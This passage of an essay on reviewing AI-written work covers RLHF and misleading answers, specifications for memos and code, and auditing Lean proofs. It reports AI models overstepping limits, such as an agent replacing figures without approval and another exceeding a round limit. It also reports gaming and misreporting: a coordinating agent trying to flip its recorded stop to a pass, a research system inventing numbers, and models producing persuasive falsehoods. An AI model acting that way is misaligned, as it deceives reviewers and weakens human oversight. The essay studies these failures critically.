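After training, the question-answering model's false arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The evaluators still used the full three minutes, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they were not putting in less effort.

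In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original paper's code and found serious problems in the story task. To save space, the training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that scored the answers was not given the stories. Under these conditions, the question-answering model could still learn to write convincing answers but could hardly learn to write correct ones.

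When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on details of the set-up. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's team that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters don't have time to read everything either.

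Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their work therefore leaves intact the finding that people accepted more of these particular models' errors, but it casts doubt on whether ordinary training makes models more misleading.

Training that rewards persuasion directly is more clearly dangerous. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for how far they changed a receiver's beliefs behaved substantially worse, and that some made things up. Explicit guidance about strategy and a reward that took honesty into account helped, without making the models less persuasive. Raters of ordinary chatbots are supposed to reward good answers rather than changes of mind, so this finding does not replicate the 2024 result.

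### Whether good prose is to blame

Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that readers often can't tell true from false in a well-written text, subject to the reservations about topics. It can't establish that good writing causes the failure, because all six summaries were well written. Someone who has never heard of Theanine-B would have no way to rule it out in a badly written summary either.

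One participant said the summaries "sound believable and well written", and another judged them by how the text "flowed". In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) likewise observed that people evaluating models' answers relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. But neither study compared well-written text with poorly written text.

A proper test would give randomly chosen readers the same claims in polished and clumsy versions. *Style over Substance?* (2026) shows how to prepare the texts, although its reviewers were AI models. It rewrote research papers to sound more or less confident and used an automatic measure of agreement to check that the content stayed the same.

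The experiments on people that come closest to testing this each have a drawback. In *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 17 experienced peer reviewers original research abstracts, paraphrases by Google's Gemini that were supposed to keep the meaning, and versions Gemini had generated from parts of the papers. The reviewers thought the paraphrases were more honest. But the group was tiny, and the paraphrases also put each abstract into a standard order, from background to conclusion, so the wording was not the only change.

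In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), viewers rated a video message's credibility at 5.8 out of 7 when the picture was less clear, down from 6.2. Many also suspected that someone had digitally altered the less clear version, which alone could explain the lower rating.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that people editing research abstracts were more confident in their edits when a model had written the starting text, largely because they found that text more readable. But the experiment measured readability by asking the editors, so their confidence could have influenced their answers. Reviewers accepted the edited abstracts at similar rates whether a person or a model had written the first version.

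The best evidence against a simple fluency effect comes from *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told 306 people that they were testing a translation system, which supposedly turned an English text into Chinese and back. The result was either an easy-to-read version that left a lot out or a more faithful one, and the original stayed on the screen for comparison. If people simply preferred whatever was easiest to read, they should have preferred the easier version.

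For simple stories, people rated the faithful version 0.58 points higher than the easy version on a 7-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, whose sentences averaged 72 words, they rated the two versions almost the same. Yet the easy version of the *Meditations* had lost far more of the original, with a vocabulary overlap of 14%, compared with 45% for the faithful version. Mao and colleagues tested the two versions in separate periods rather than assigning people to them at random, so differences between the groups may partly explain the results.

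This suggests that readers can avoid being misled by easy prose when they understand the source well enough to compare it with the claim. It also suggests that putting the source next to the claim is not enough if the source is a technical report that the reviewer can't follow.

In the experiment with black and yellow ink, people were more sceptical of the harder-to-read statements, whether they were true or false. If good prose works the same way, it makes readers trust everything on the page more, and a reader who learned to ignore how well a text is written would become more suspicious without getting better at finding errors.

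Warnings seem to have much the same effect. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, warnings that AI can be wrong lowered people's trust in the system but did not stop them from relying on particular misleading articles. Zhang and colleagues also cite Altay and Gilardi, who found that people thought headlines with an AI label were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person.

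Labels can also raise trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts reported more trust when they knew whether a model had been involved fully, partly or not at all. Higher trust is no more helpful than lower trust to someone looking for errors. Readers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did separate true from fabricated summaries somewhat better under the "Made with AI" banner, but the difference in topics could account for some or all of the improvement. A banner on the bus memo would apply equally to all 60 claims, so the manager would still have to work out which to check.

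## Writing a short specification that states what the person wanted

The manager could decide more quickly which of the memo's 60 claims to check if he knew what the analyst had wanted from the model. The obvious way to find out is to ask her for the prompt. Many people who find AI-written essays online also ask for the prompt, and some would rather read it than the essay.

### What the prompt leaves out

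The request makes sense when a single prompt produced the whole work. The analyst's 150-word note contains everything she contributed, and the manager can read it in a minute and see that it doesn't mention an eight-year lease. He can also give the note to a model and ask for the two pages he needs. An author who has told a model exactly what to argue, in what order and for which readers has written most of an essay, and those instructions may be better than the model's longer version.

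Still, the prompt can't always replace the work. The memo has 40 sources that the analyst's note lacks, and many of them may be useful. Models also respond differently to the same prompt each time, so a board member who gave the note to a model again might get a memo with a ten-year lease and different figures.

Prompts become much less informative in long sessions. The analyst might ask for a section on government grants in her third message and drop the idea in her twentieth. She might paste in a manufacturer's brochure, and the manager couldn't tell which of its claims she agreed with. She might also make decisions without writing anything. If she read page 9 and thought the eight-year lease term sounded right, she accepted it by leaving it alone, but the transcript would look the same if she had never opened page 9.

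Even a direct answer can be a poor record of what someone wanted. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) gives an example from the revision of a technical book with Claude Code. The agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. Abdo and Brom replied with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as permission and replaced the figures, although a second agent had warned that nobody had approved the work. Abdo and Brom objected when they saw the result and ordered the agent to undo it.

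The manager would learn more from a full log of the session than from the prompt, but he would need time to read it. A specification is quicker to read because it is a short, structured statement of what the work must claim or do, within what limits, and how to tell whether it does. The analyst would write it before the model starts and hand it in with the memo.

### The parts of a specification

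Programmers have the most experience with writing such specifications. In spec-driven development, a person or an agent writes a specification first, and an agent then writes code to match it. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Piskala (2026) describes a developer who asks a model to add photo sharing to an app. The model has to guess which file formats to allow, how large a photo can be and who can delete it. In Piskala's specified version, users can upload JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 MB, and only the uploader can delete a photo. In mathematics, the statement of a theorem similarly specifies what its proof must show.

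A specification for a memo or report needs six parts:

- The purpose: who will use the work, and for what.
- The claims the author will defend if someone questions her.
- The constraints, such as limits on length, sources or methods.
- What is out of scope, especially things a model might reasonably add.
- Acceptance tests, which another person can use to tell whether the work is finished and does what it should.
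- The points left to the model.

Software templates already have most of these parts. For example, *How to Avoid AI Code Slop* (Jain) recommends two or three sentences on scope, a list of acceptance criteria and a note on what is out of scope. The list of claims matters more in prose than in code, because a memo has to persuade people and somebody has to answer for it.

For the bus memo, the analyst might write about 140 words:

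> Purpose: Help the board decide in two weeks whether to lease or buy electric buses.  
> Claims I will defend: We should lease. Battery prices are falling, so buying now means overpaying. Nobody in our workshop is trained to service electric buses.  
> Constraints: Write at most four pages. Use figures from the past two years. Give both figures where good sources disagree.  
> Out of scope: Which manufacturer to choose, where to build charging depots, and whether to retrain staff.  
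> Acceptance tests: Page one contains the recommendation and both reasons. Each figure appears in the source cited for it. The memo compares the buses' range on our coldest days with the length of our longest route. It gives at least one argument for buying.  
> Left to the model: Wording, order, choice of sources, and examples from other cities. Anything else needs my approval.

The acceptance tests are the hardest part to write. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, an AI reviewer checked each specification against a fixed list of defects. Reports survive for four specifications, and the reviewer found problems serious enough to delay all four, most often technical claims without proof and subjective acceptance criteria. For example, "The memo treats the case for buying fairly" is subjective. "The memo gives at least one argument for buying" is a weaker test, but two people who apply it will probably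 agree on the result.

A test also has to be able to fail. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) ran two kinds of tests on code written for a completely different task. Conditions describing the specific behaviour that the programmer wanted still passed for 1.4% of the tasks. Test commands taken from the programmers' sessions passed for 51.4%, because many of them only checked something general, such as whether the program could be built. "The memo cites its sources" is similarly general, since nearly any memo a model writes would pass.

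The line on scope helps the reviewer and can also change what an agent does. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot experiment by Qu and colleagues, who gave a coding agent two versions of 76 harmless tasks. The agent never went beyond the request when the prompt ended with a statement of what it was and wasn't allowed to do, but went beyond it in 17.1% of runs without that statement.

But agents don't reliably follow everything in a specification. In another test that Abdo and Brom cite, which covered rules about scope, order of work and reporting, the best system followed 70.1% of the individual rules, and only 19.0% of tasks met all of them. So the reviewer still has to compare the work with the specification.

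### Sorting the memo

The manager can start by sorting the paragraphs into three groups. A paragraph is required if it states or supports one of the analyst's claims, or if it is needed to pass an acceptance test. It is permitted if it covers a point left to the model. Anything else is unrequested.

| What the memo contains | Group | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation to lease | Required | Asks the analyst to defend it |
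| A figure for the fall in battery prices | Required | Opens the source |
| One figure for range in winter, although two studies disagree | Required, but breaks a constraint | Asks for the other figure |
| Two pages on how other cities lease buses | Permitted | Checks a few claims, or cuts the pages |
| A plan to retrain the mechanics | Unrequested and out of scope | Deletes it |
| The eight-year lease | Unrequested | Asks the analyst whether she wants it |

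He then checks the memo against the specification to see what is missing. The memo never compares the buses' winter range with the authority's longest route, for example, so it fails one of the acceptance tests. It is also 12 pages long instead of four.

An unrequested paragraph may still be useful. Comparing the cost of leasing with the cost of buying requires assuming a lease length, and the analyst may decide that eight years is reasonable. She should then add that assumption to the claims she will defend. If she doesn't want a paragraph, the manager can delete it without checking it. At five minutes per claim, cutting 15 unrequested claims would save him 75 minutes.

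### An efficiency paper without an efficiency test

Sakana's AI Scientist, announced in 2024, shows why a stated goal is not enough. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran it with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. They asked for ways to make recommender systems, which suggest films or products, use less energy. They supplied two ideas and a working program that predicted film ratings and measured its accuracy by RMSE, the typical size of its errors. The system added ten ideas, failed to get five of the 12 experiments to run, and wrote papers about the other seven.

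One of the papers described its algorithm as energy-efficient. As evidence, it reported better accuracy and a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds. It didn't discuss whether the one-second difference was meaningful or mention that the new version used more memory.

According to Rasheed and colleagues, the runs in what appears to be the same case used 23% more computation. That figure does not appear in Beel and colleagues' account of the experiments, which is the better source for the numbers because it is first-hand. Both accounts describe the same basic mistake. The goal was to use fewer resources, but the experiment used more, and the paper presented better accuracy as a success.

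The system had a written goal from the start, so a purpose line would not have helped. Rasheed and colleagues argue that systems like this lose track of their constraints because they keep them only as text in the prompt, which later steps can overlook. The reviewing stage then checks whether a paper is internally consistent, when it should check whether the experiment answers the original question. The AI Scientist's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, often because they used only one small dataset, but it missed the most serious flaws.

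An acceptance test would have exposed the problem:

> Over ten runs on the same computer, the new method uses less energy than the original program, and its RMSE is at most 1% worse. Otherwise, the paper must report that the method failed.

A reviewer with this test would look for an energy measurement from each run and would not accept one second of training time as a substitute. If Rasheed and colleagues' figure is right, a similar test for lower computation would have failed immediately, because computation was 23% higher.

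A constraint could have exposed another failure in the same evaluation. The system was supposed to test a way of saving energy when estimating a program's accuracy, at settings 2, 3, 4 and 5. It tested only setting 2 and never reran the standard method for comparison. Its results made the new method look better than the standard one, which the new method's design makes impossible. If the specification had required results for all four settings and the standard method, a reviewer would have expected five rows in the results table.

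A model could still fill in the missing rows. Four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers, so the reviewer needs to apply the tests to the program's output files as well as the paper.

### Benefits, costs and decay in software

The broadest evidence about specifications written for AI comes from Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and analysed discussions on Reddit. They also collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public projects and studied 266 popular, active projects more closely. The practice is very new, with 92% of the files dating from 2026.

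Most of the practitioners found that agents worked more reliably with a specification. Programmers said they debugged less and that agents could handle longer tasks with less supervision. But models were improving at the same time, and nobody could separate the two effects. After months of use, one team on Reddit wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Its runs with a specification took about twice as long as runs without one and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

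Some of the benefit may come from writing the specification, so it could help the analyst even if the agent ignores it. One practitioner reads each draft while asking "is that what I want?" Agarwal and colleagues suggest testing this idea by running the same tasks under three conditions: the agent gets a specification, somebody writes one but withholds it from the agent, or nobody writes one.

A few people also reported that programmers and colleagues in other roles understood each other's work better when they exchanged specifications, a benefit closer to what the bus manager needs. One product owner said, "Now I see what my developers are doing." Teams of only programmers noticed less difference.

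Reviewing a specification takes time, too. Jain, who runs Aviator, a company that sells tools to programmers, describes a trial in which his engineers spent about ten hours reviewing one before an agent wrote roughly 6,000 lines of code. They found a missing requirement and a reference to a database table that didn't exist, and ended up with a list of 65 items to check. A second agent compared the code with the list in six minutes and reported that 60 items passed, four failed and one passed in part.

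Human reviewers then found mostly naming and convention problems in the code, along with a few bugs. Jain had no comparison group, and his company has an interest in the result. Ten hours might be reasonable for a large feature but would be far too long for a four-page memo.

A specification and the finished work can also differ. Suppose a specification requires a website to log users out after 30 minutes. Agarwal and colleagues call it implementation drift if the agent sets the limit to 60, and spec decay if somebody later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the code. An automated check can detect that the two numbers differ, but a person has to decide which one is wrong.

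How much decay matters depends on how long people will use the specification. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes between writing one for a single task, keeping it for later maintenance, and treating it as the main document, so that people edit the specification and never the code. The bus memo needs only a specification for a single task. Once the board has voted, the specification can go into a folder with the memo.

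People who revise a handbook every year need a stricter rule, such as the one in *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)*, which is to correct the prompt before the code. This rule is easy to break under pressure. One practitioner told Agarwal and colleagues that there was no time to write a specification for an urgent repair.

The public projects can't show how common decay is. In the closer study, 81.5% of the specification files had only one recorded version, but those files may still have been updated. The count restarts whenever someone moves a file, and the most popular tool moves the record of every completed change.

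### Whether agents keep to the plan

Abdo and Brom's study is closer to the memo, because five of their nine pieces of work were books, research material or a paper. In their workflow, the user approves a specification, a plan and a task list before an agent starts. Each task names the files that the agent may change. After each group of tasks, a coordinating agent compares the project folder with an earlier inventory and is supposed to stop if anything else has changed.

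The coordinating agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from cloud-sync software, and others from changes that Abdo and Brom had requested along the way. Only one came from an agent doing its assigned task. This is weak reassurance, because there was no comparison without the checks and the coordinating agent judged its own work. It stopped in only four of the 11 cases. In another, it recorded a stop and then tried to change the record to a pass, but edited the wrong line.

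Abdo and Brom conclude that ordinary software should run such checks, because a model can ignore an instruction or change its own verdict. They cite an experiment by Dhruv and colleagues in which an agent with a written limit of 30 rounds ran for 67. A word processor can enforce a four-page limit on the memo, but somebody still has to judge whether each paragraph belongs in it.

Abdo and Brom also designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code carried out much of the analysis. Their results therefore can't show that the specifications prevented mistakes.

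### Recovering a specification afterwards

Often nobody has written a specification. AfterVibe, Paltenghi and Chandra's system, tries to recover one from a finished programming session:

1. A model reads the conversation and the resulting code, and writes a specification.
2. A second agent, which has seen neither, gets the specification and the project as it was before the session, and tries to make the same change.
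3. Other agents compare the new code with the original and give it a score.

The score is 3*T* + 2*C* + *A*, with a maximum of 6. *T* is the share of tests the new code passes, and *C* is the share of behavioural conditions it meets. *A* is 1 if a model judges that the new code as a whole does what the programmer wanted, and 0 if not.

Paltenghi and Chandra tried this on 72 code changes from one company. They compared specifications of three lengths with the summaries programmers had written for their reviewers.

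| What the second agent received | Average length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer's own summary | 2,129 | 4.23 |
| Short specification | 2,117 | 4.81 |
| Standard specification | 6,960 | 5.06 |
| Detailed specification | 11,836 | 5.55 |

The short specifications did better than the summaries at almost the same length. In one case, a programmer had changed a tool that deletes old records. The summary gave the general idea but left out that the tool must count failures to read a record separately from failures to delete one. Code based on the summary scored 0.5, and code based on AfterVibe's standard specification scored 6. The summaries had a disadvantage, though, because programmers write them for people who also have the code.

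The detailed specifications scored highest partly because they copied many names and values from the original code. Paltenghi and Chandra revised the standard specifications that had not received full marks, up to three times each, and raised the average from 5.06 to 5.74. They kept the best score for each task, so some of the increase is probably luck.

These scores measure how well a specification describes the finished code, which may differ from what the programmer wanted. AfterVibe treats whatever the programmer asked for, corrected or accepted as a requirement. If a similar system read the analyst's session, it could easily list the eight-year lease among the requirements, because she left it in.

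A recovered specification could still help her manager if he treats it as a list of questions. The analyst could mark which decisions in it were hers, which she is happy to adopt, and which she had never noticed. Paltenghi and Chandra leave for future research how well such specifications work for human reviewers.

### When the specification is the problem

Agents also drafted most of the specifications that Agarwal and colleagues heard about, while people supplied the intent and corrected the drafts. Most of the practitioners who had not built tools read the drafts only in part or had another agent review them. When the same agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in all three, and the tests will still pass.

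In that situation, a specification can be worse than none. Suppose a model drafts the specification for the bus memo and includes an eight-year lease among the claims, and the analyst approves it without reading it properly. The manager will then sort the lease into the required group and assume that the analyst wants it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even if agents produce everything else. The analyst should also write the claims and the limits on scope herself. In the example, these take fewer than 40 words.

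Many specifications are too long for anyone to read carefully. The plan in which Claude invented a refund format was a 20-page specification, with the mistake on page 12. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the typical specification had 673 words, and an estimated 77.6% contained details of how to build the software. Most of those named particular functions, files or versions, which programmers often change without changing what the software does. Such details make a specification longer and more likely to go out of date.

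Piskala sensibly recommends adding detail only where a reader could understand a requirement in more than one way. AfterVibe's results suggest that brevity does fairly little harm, since the short specifications were less than a third as long as the standard ones but scored only 0.25 points lower.

Things the author never thought of are harder to deal with. The analyst's specification offers some protection against unwanted additions, because anything she hasn't asked for or left to the model needs her approval. That is how the manager notices the eight-year lease, even though the specification doesn't mention leases. But it can't protect the board from an important omission. The analyst excluded charging depots, so if the cost of charging equipment would decide the question, a memo could pass every acceptance test and still lead the board to the wrong decision.

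People also find out what they want while the work is under way, as several practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues. If the analyst reads the first draft and realises that the board will ask about charging, she should revise the specification and date the change. Abdo and Brom's workflow had no procedure for this, so some of their own requests during the work showed up as undeclared changes.

### Whether reviewers catch more errors

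None of these studies compared reviewers who had a specification with reviewers who checked the same work without one. Piskala mentions controlled studies in which human-refined specifications cut errors in AI-written code by up to 50%. If that figure is right, it measures how well models write code and doesn't show whether a specification helps a person notice more of the errors that remain.

There are two indirect hints that writing a specification might help. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, most practitioners who set or checked acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agents' tests, did not describe verification as a problem, although they may have been more careful people anyway. Abdo and Brom also cite a 1995 experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili, in which people inspecting software requirements found more faults when they had instructions for finding particular kinds than when they used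 a general checklist or no method. But the instructions described mistakes to look for, while a specification describes what the author wanted.

Researchers could test the specification directly with the bus memo. They would plant the same errors in every copy, including an invented source, an overstated claim and a lease term that nobody chose, and give the specification to half the reviewers. The specification would probably help most with the lease term and least with the invented source, which reviewers can find only by looking it up. It might also make reviewers miss more errors in paragraphs that match what the analyst asked for. The researchers would therefore need to count each kind of error separately, and record how long the reviewers took. A third group could receive a specification that a model had written and nobody had read.

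## Machine-checked proofs: reading a short statement instead of a long argument

The bus memo's specification helps the manager, but he still has to judge whether each paragraph meets it. A mathematician can leave the checking of a proof to a computer, because fixed rules determine whether each step follows from earlier ones. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

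Lean, the language the Riemann proof is written in, keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. The statement is often a few lines long, while the proof can run to millions. A model can write the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step, so a person only has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem. The manager would be in the same position if he could read one sentence of the memo and have a machine check the other 12 pages.

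### Auditing a Lean proof

An auditor has four questions to answer, in this order:

1. Does the formal statement say what the theorem says?
2. Are its definitions standard?
3. Which axioms does the proof use?
4. Does the checker accept the file?

The statement is the first thing to check, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem is easy to mistake for a proof of the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on auditing AI-written Lean code, looks at 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture (1960) in full generality, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

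People also overstate their own results. *The Footprint Moved* reports a similar audit that the hobby website Artificial Wasteland ran on the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

The definitions matter because they determine what the statement means. Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that human experts check carefully. If a statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, the auditor has little left to read. Otherwise, there can be much more. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have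 checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. Lean has three standard axioms, but anyone can add more, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof, and Lean fills the gap with a special axiom. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so the auditor can find both problems in seconds.

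The last step is to compile the code and have the kernel check it, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic had lent him a 96-core machine.

Compiling is not always enough either, because Lean code can run other programs and change how Lean displays a statement. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends Comparator for them. This tool builds the proof in an isolated environment, exports it in a plain format and checks the export. It also confirms that the proved theorem matches a statement the auditor wrote separately.

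The kernel itself can contain mistakes. AI agents became good at finding them in 2026, and Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs in August. In response, they shipped four additional kernels with Lean so that a mistake in one is unlikely to affect the rest (De Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Joachim Breitner, who supervised its development, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless asked to.

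### How a wrong definition ruins a valid proof

The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians have worked on it since the 19th century. Suppose a model announces a proof and supplies this Lean definition and statement, followed by a proof of a few lines:

```
def MyPrime (p : Nat) := 1 < p ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ (p ∣ d)

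theorem twin_primes : ∀ N, ∃ p, N < p ∧ MyPrime p ∧ MyPrime (p + 2)
```

The theorem states that for every number *N*, there is a larger *p* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. A prime is usually defined as a number *p* above 1 that no smaller number *d* above 1 divides. The definition here differs only in the order of its last two letters, so it requires that *p* does not divide *d*. A number never divides a smaller positive number, so every number above 1 counts as prime, including 4 and 6. The model can then prove the theorem immediately by taking *p* = *N* + 2.

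The code compiles, the axioms are standard, and every kernel accepts the proof, because the theorem is true under this definition. Only someone who reads the definition, or tests it by checking whether 4 counts as prime, will notice that the proof doesn't establish anything about primes.

A mistake that makes a statement false is much less dangerous than one that makes it easier to prove, because nobody can prove the false statement and the mistake comes to light. Xena's post gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An auditor should therefore look hardest for mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove. For the same reason, the author treats the existence of Axiom's proof as the best evidence that its definitions are right, since a randomly garbled definition of a sporadic group would probably have made the classification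 false. This argument is weaker if a model writes both the definitions and the proof, because it may then adjust a definition until the proof works.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually good case for this method because its statement is short and people had written it down in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports a formal version from the year before the proof. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version concerns every complex number *s*:

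If ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The negative even numbers are zeros mathematicians already knew about, and 1 is the only point where the function is ordinarily undefined. Levent Alpöge and Claude had no part in choosing these conditions, so they could not have made them easier to satisfy.

On 21 November, the day after Alpöge released the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland published his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

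| Question | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version | Correct |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | Exact match |
| Which axioms does it use? | Sutherland listed them for the main theorems | The three standard ones |
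| Does it compile? | Dozens of people built the library | No errors, and the same exported proof each time |
| Is the proof valid? | The official kernel and several others checked the export | Accepted |

The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. According to Sutherland's page, one independent kernel, nanoda, checked it in 28 minutes with 80 parallel threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes with 64.

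Sutherland, like Rubinstein, ran his checks with Claude Code, and Claude had also written con-leche under Breitner's supervision. So Claude helped write the proof, build one of the checkers and run the others. That would be a serious problem if anyone had relied on Claude's opinion of the proof, but nanoda's developers work independently, the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

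None of this required a person to read the argument, and trying to would have been hopeless. Jay (2026), in the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, says that only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained any comments. Volunteers found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code and that the rest builds the mathematics it needs. When they tried to delete unused code automatically, they could remove only about 8%, and what remained never compiled.

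On 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Jay reports that building the original proof took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, while the 76,000-line version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one. Rubinstein confirmed that its theorem statements are identical to the original ones, and all six kernels accepted it.

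The rewrite removed more than 99% of the code, yet nobody had to audit the statement again. If a model rewrote the bus memo as thoroughly, the manager would have to check the whole memo again.

Certification also leaves most of the mathematics unexplained. By 22 November, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 further assumptions without proving any of them outright. Mathematicians therefore knew the theorem was true before they had a complete explanation they could read. The certificate doesn't record who had the ideas either. That information comes from Alpöge's own account.

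### What a proved program is proved to do

Programmers can use the same method to prove that software behaves as intended. In a March 2026 talk, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, described an early example in which a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used open-source data compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct. He wrote on a slide that this held "For every possible input" (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). His slides for a May talk, also titled *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), show the theorem itself. For any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, or about a gigabyte, compressing the data at any compression level and then decompressing it gives back the original.

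That is a strong guarantee, since no set of tests could cover every file of that size. But the theorem doesn't cover a two-gigabyte file. It also applies only to data that this compressor produced, so it doesn't establish how the program handles a damaged file or one built by an attacker. Nor does it guarantee that the compressed file is smaller than the original, since a "compressor" that changed nothing would satisfy an equation of the same form. A company that stores large backups would have to read the size limit in the theorem to learn that the proof may not cover its files.

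In larger programs, the proofs usually cover only a few parts. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes an entire blogging website written in Lean and marks the few properties that Lean proves. Ordinary tests cover much of the rest. A reader therefore learns little from being told that a program is written in Lean unless its author also lists what the proofs establish.

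### When the proof is in prose

Many AI-generated proofs come as ordinary papers, sometimes with a Lean version alongside. The Lean version may not check the paper's argument, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. A model asked to prove a given theorem in Lean succeeds as soon as the proof compiles, even if its argument is quite different from the one in the paper. They found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. Such a mismatch doesn't refute the theorem, which the Lean proof can establish by itself, but it leaves the written argument unchecked.

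People then have to read the paper. For *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki examined the reviews of ten results that OpenAI had announced on 1 August. An internal model had produced the arguments, people had prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model had then written Lean versions. The audit sorts reviews by who did the work:

- **H:** A person wrote the review and disclosed no substantial help from generative AI.
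- **HA:** A person wrote the review and disclosed substantial help from AI.
- **AH:** A model produced or led the analysis, and a person checked it, adopted it and took responsibility for it.

These labels are useful, and a similar scheme would work for memos or code. But they depend on disclosure, and Sienicki and Sienicki leave a review unclassified when the record is unclear. They don't report how many reviews fall into each class, so a reader can't tell how much of this "human audit" people did. They also took part in the reviews they assess and used AI to help write the article.

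There were 18 reports on the ten chapters. Chapter 5 had three, six chapters had two each, and Chapters 4, 6 and 9 had one each. No report contains a confirmed major error that still stands. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating the 18 reports as 18 independent reviewers or 18 complete checks. One report on Chapter 1 recalculated a central constant, about 0.6044, but did not rederive all the estimates behind the result. Of the two reports on Chapter 8, one recommended minor revisions and the other major ones, on the grounds that parts of the argument were too compressed to verify.

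Later research can be better evidence than another favourable report. One later paper proved a stronger version of Chapter 7's main theorem. If that paper uses the same definitions as Chapter 7 and its proof is correct, Chapter 7's theorem is true even if the chapter's own proof contains a mistake.

In Chapter 6, an early review wrongly objected that a formula confused the probability of failure with the probability of success. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one letter, which turned failure into success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but the reviewers withdrew it because the paper's formula was different. People who check a Lean export can avoid this kind of mistake by comparing their files' digital fingerprints with published ones, such as those Sutherland published for the Riemann proof.

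### Which other work could use the method

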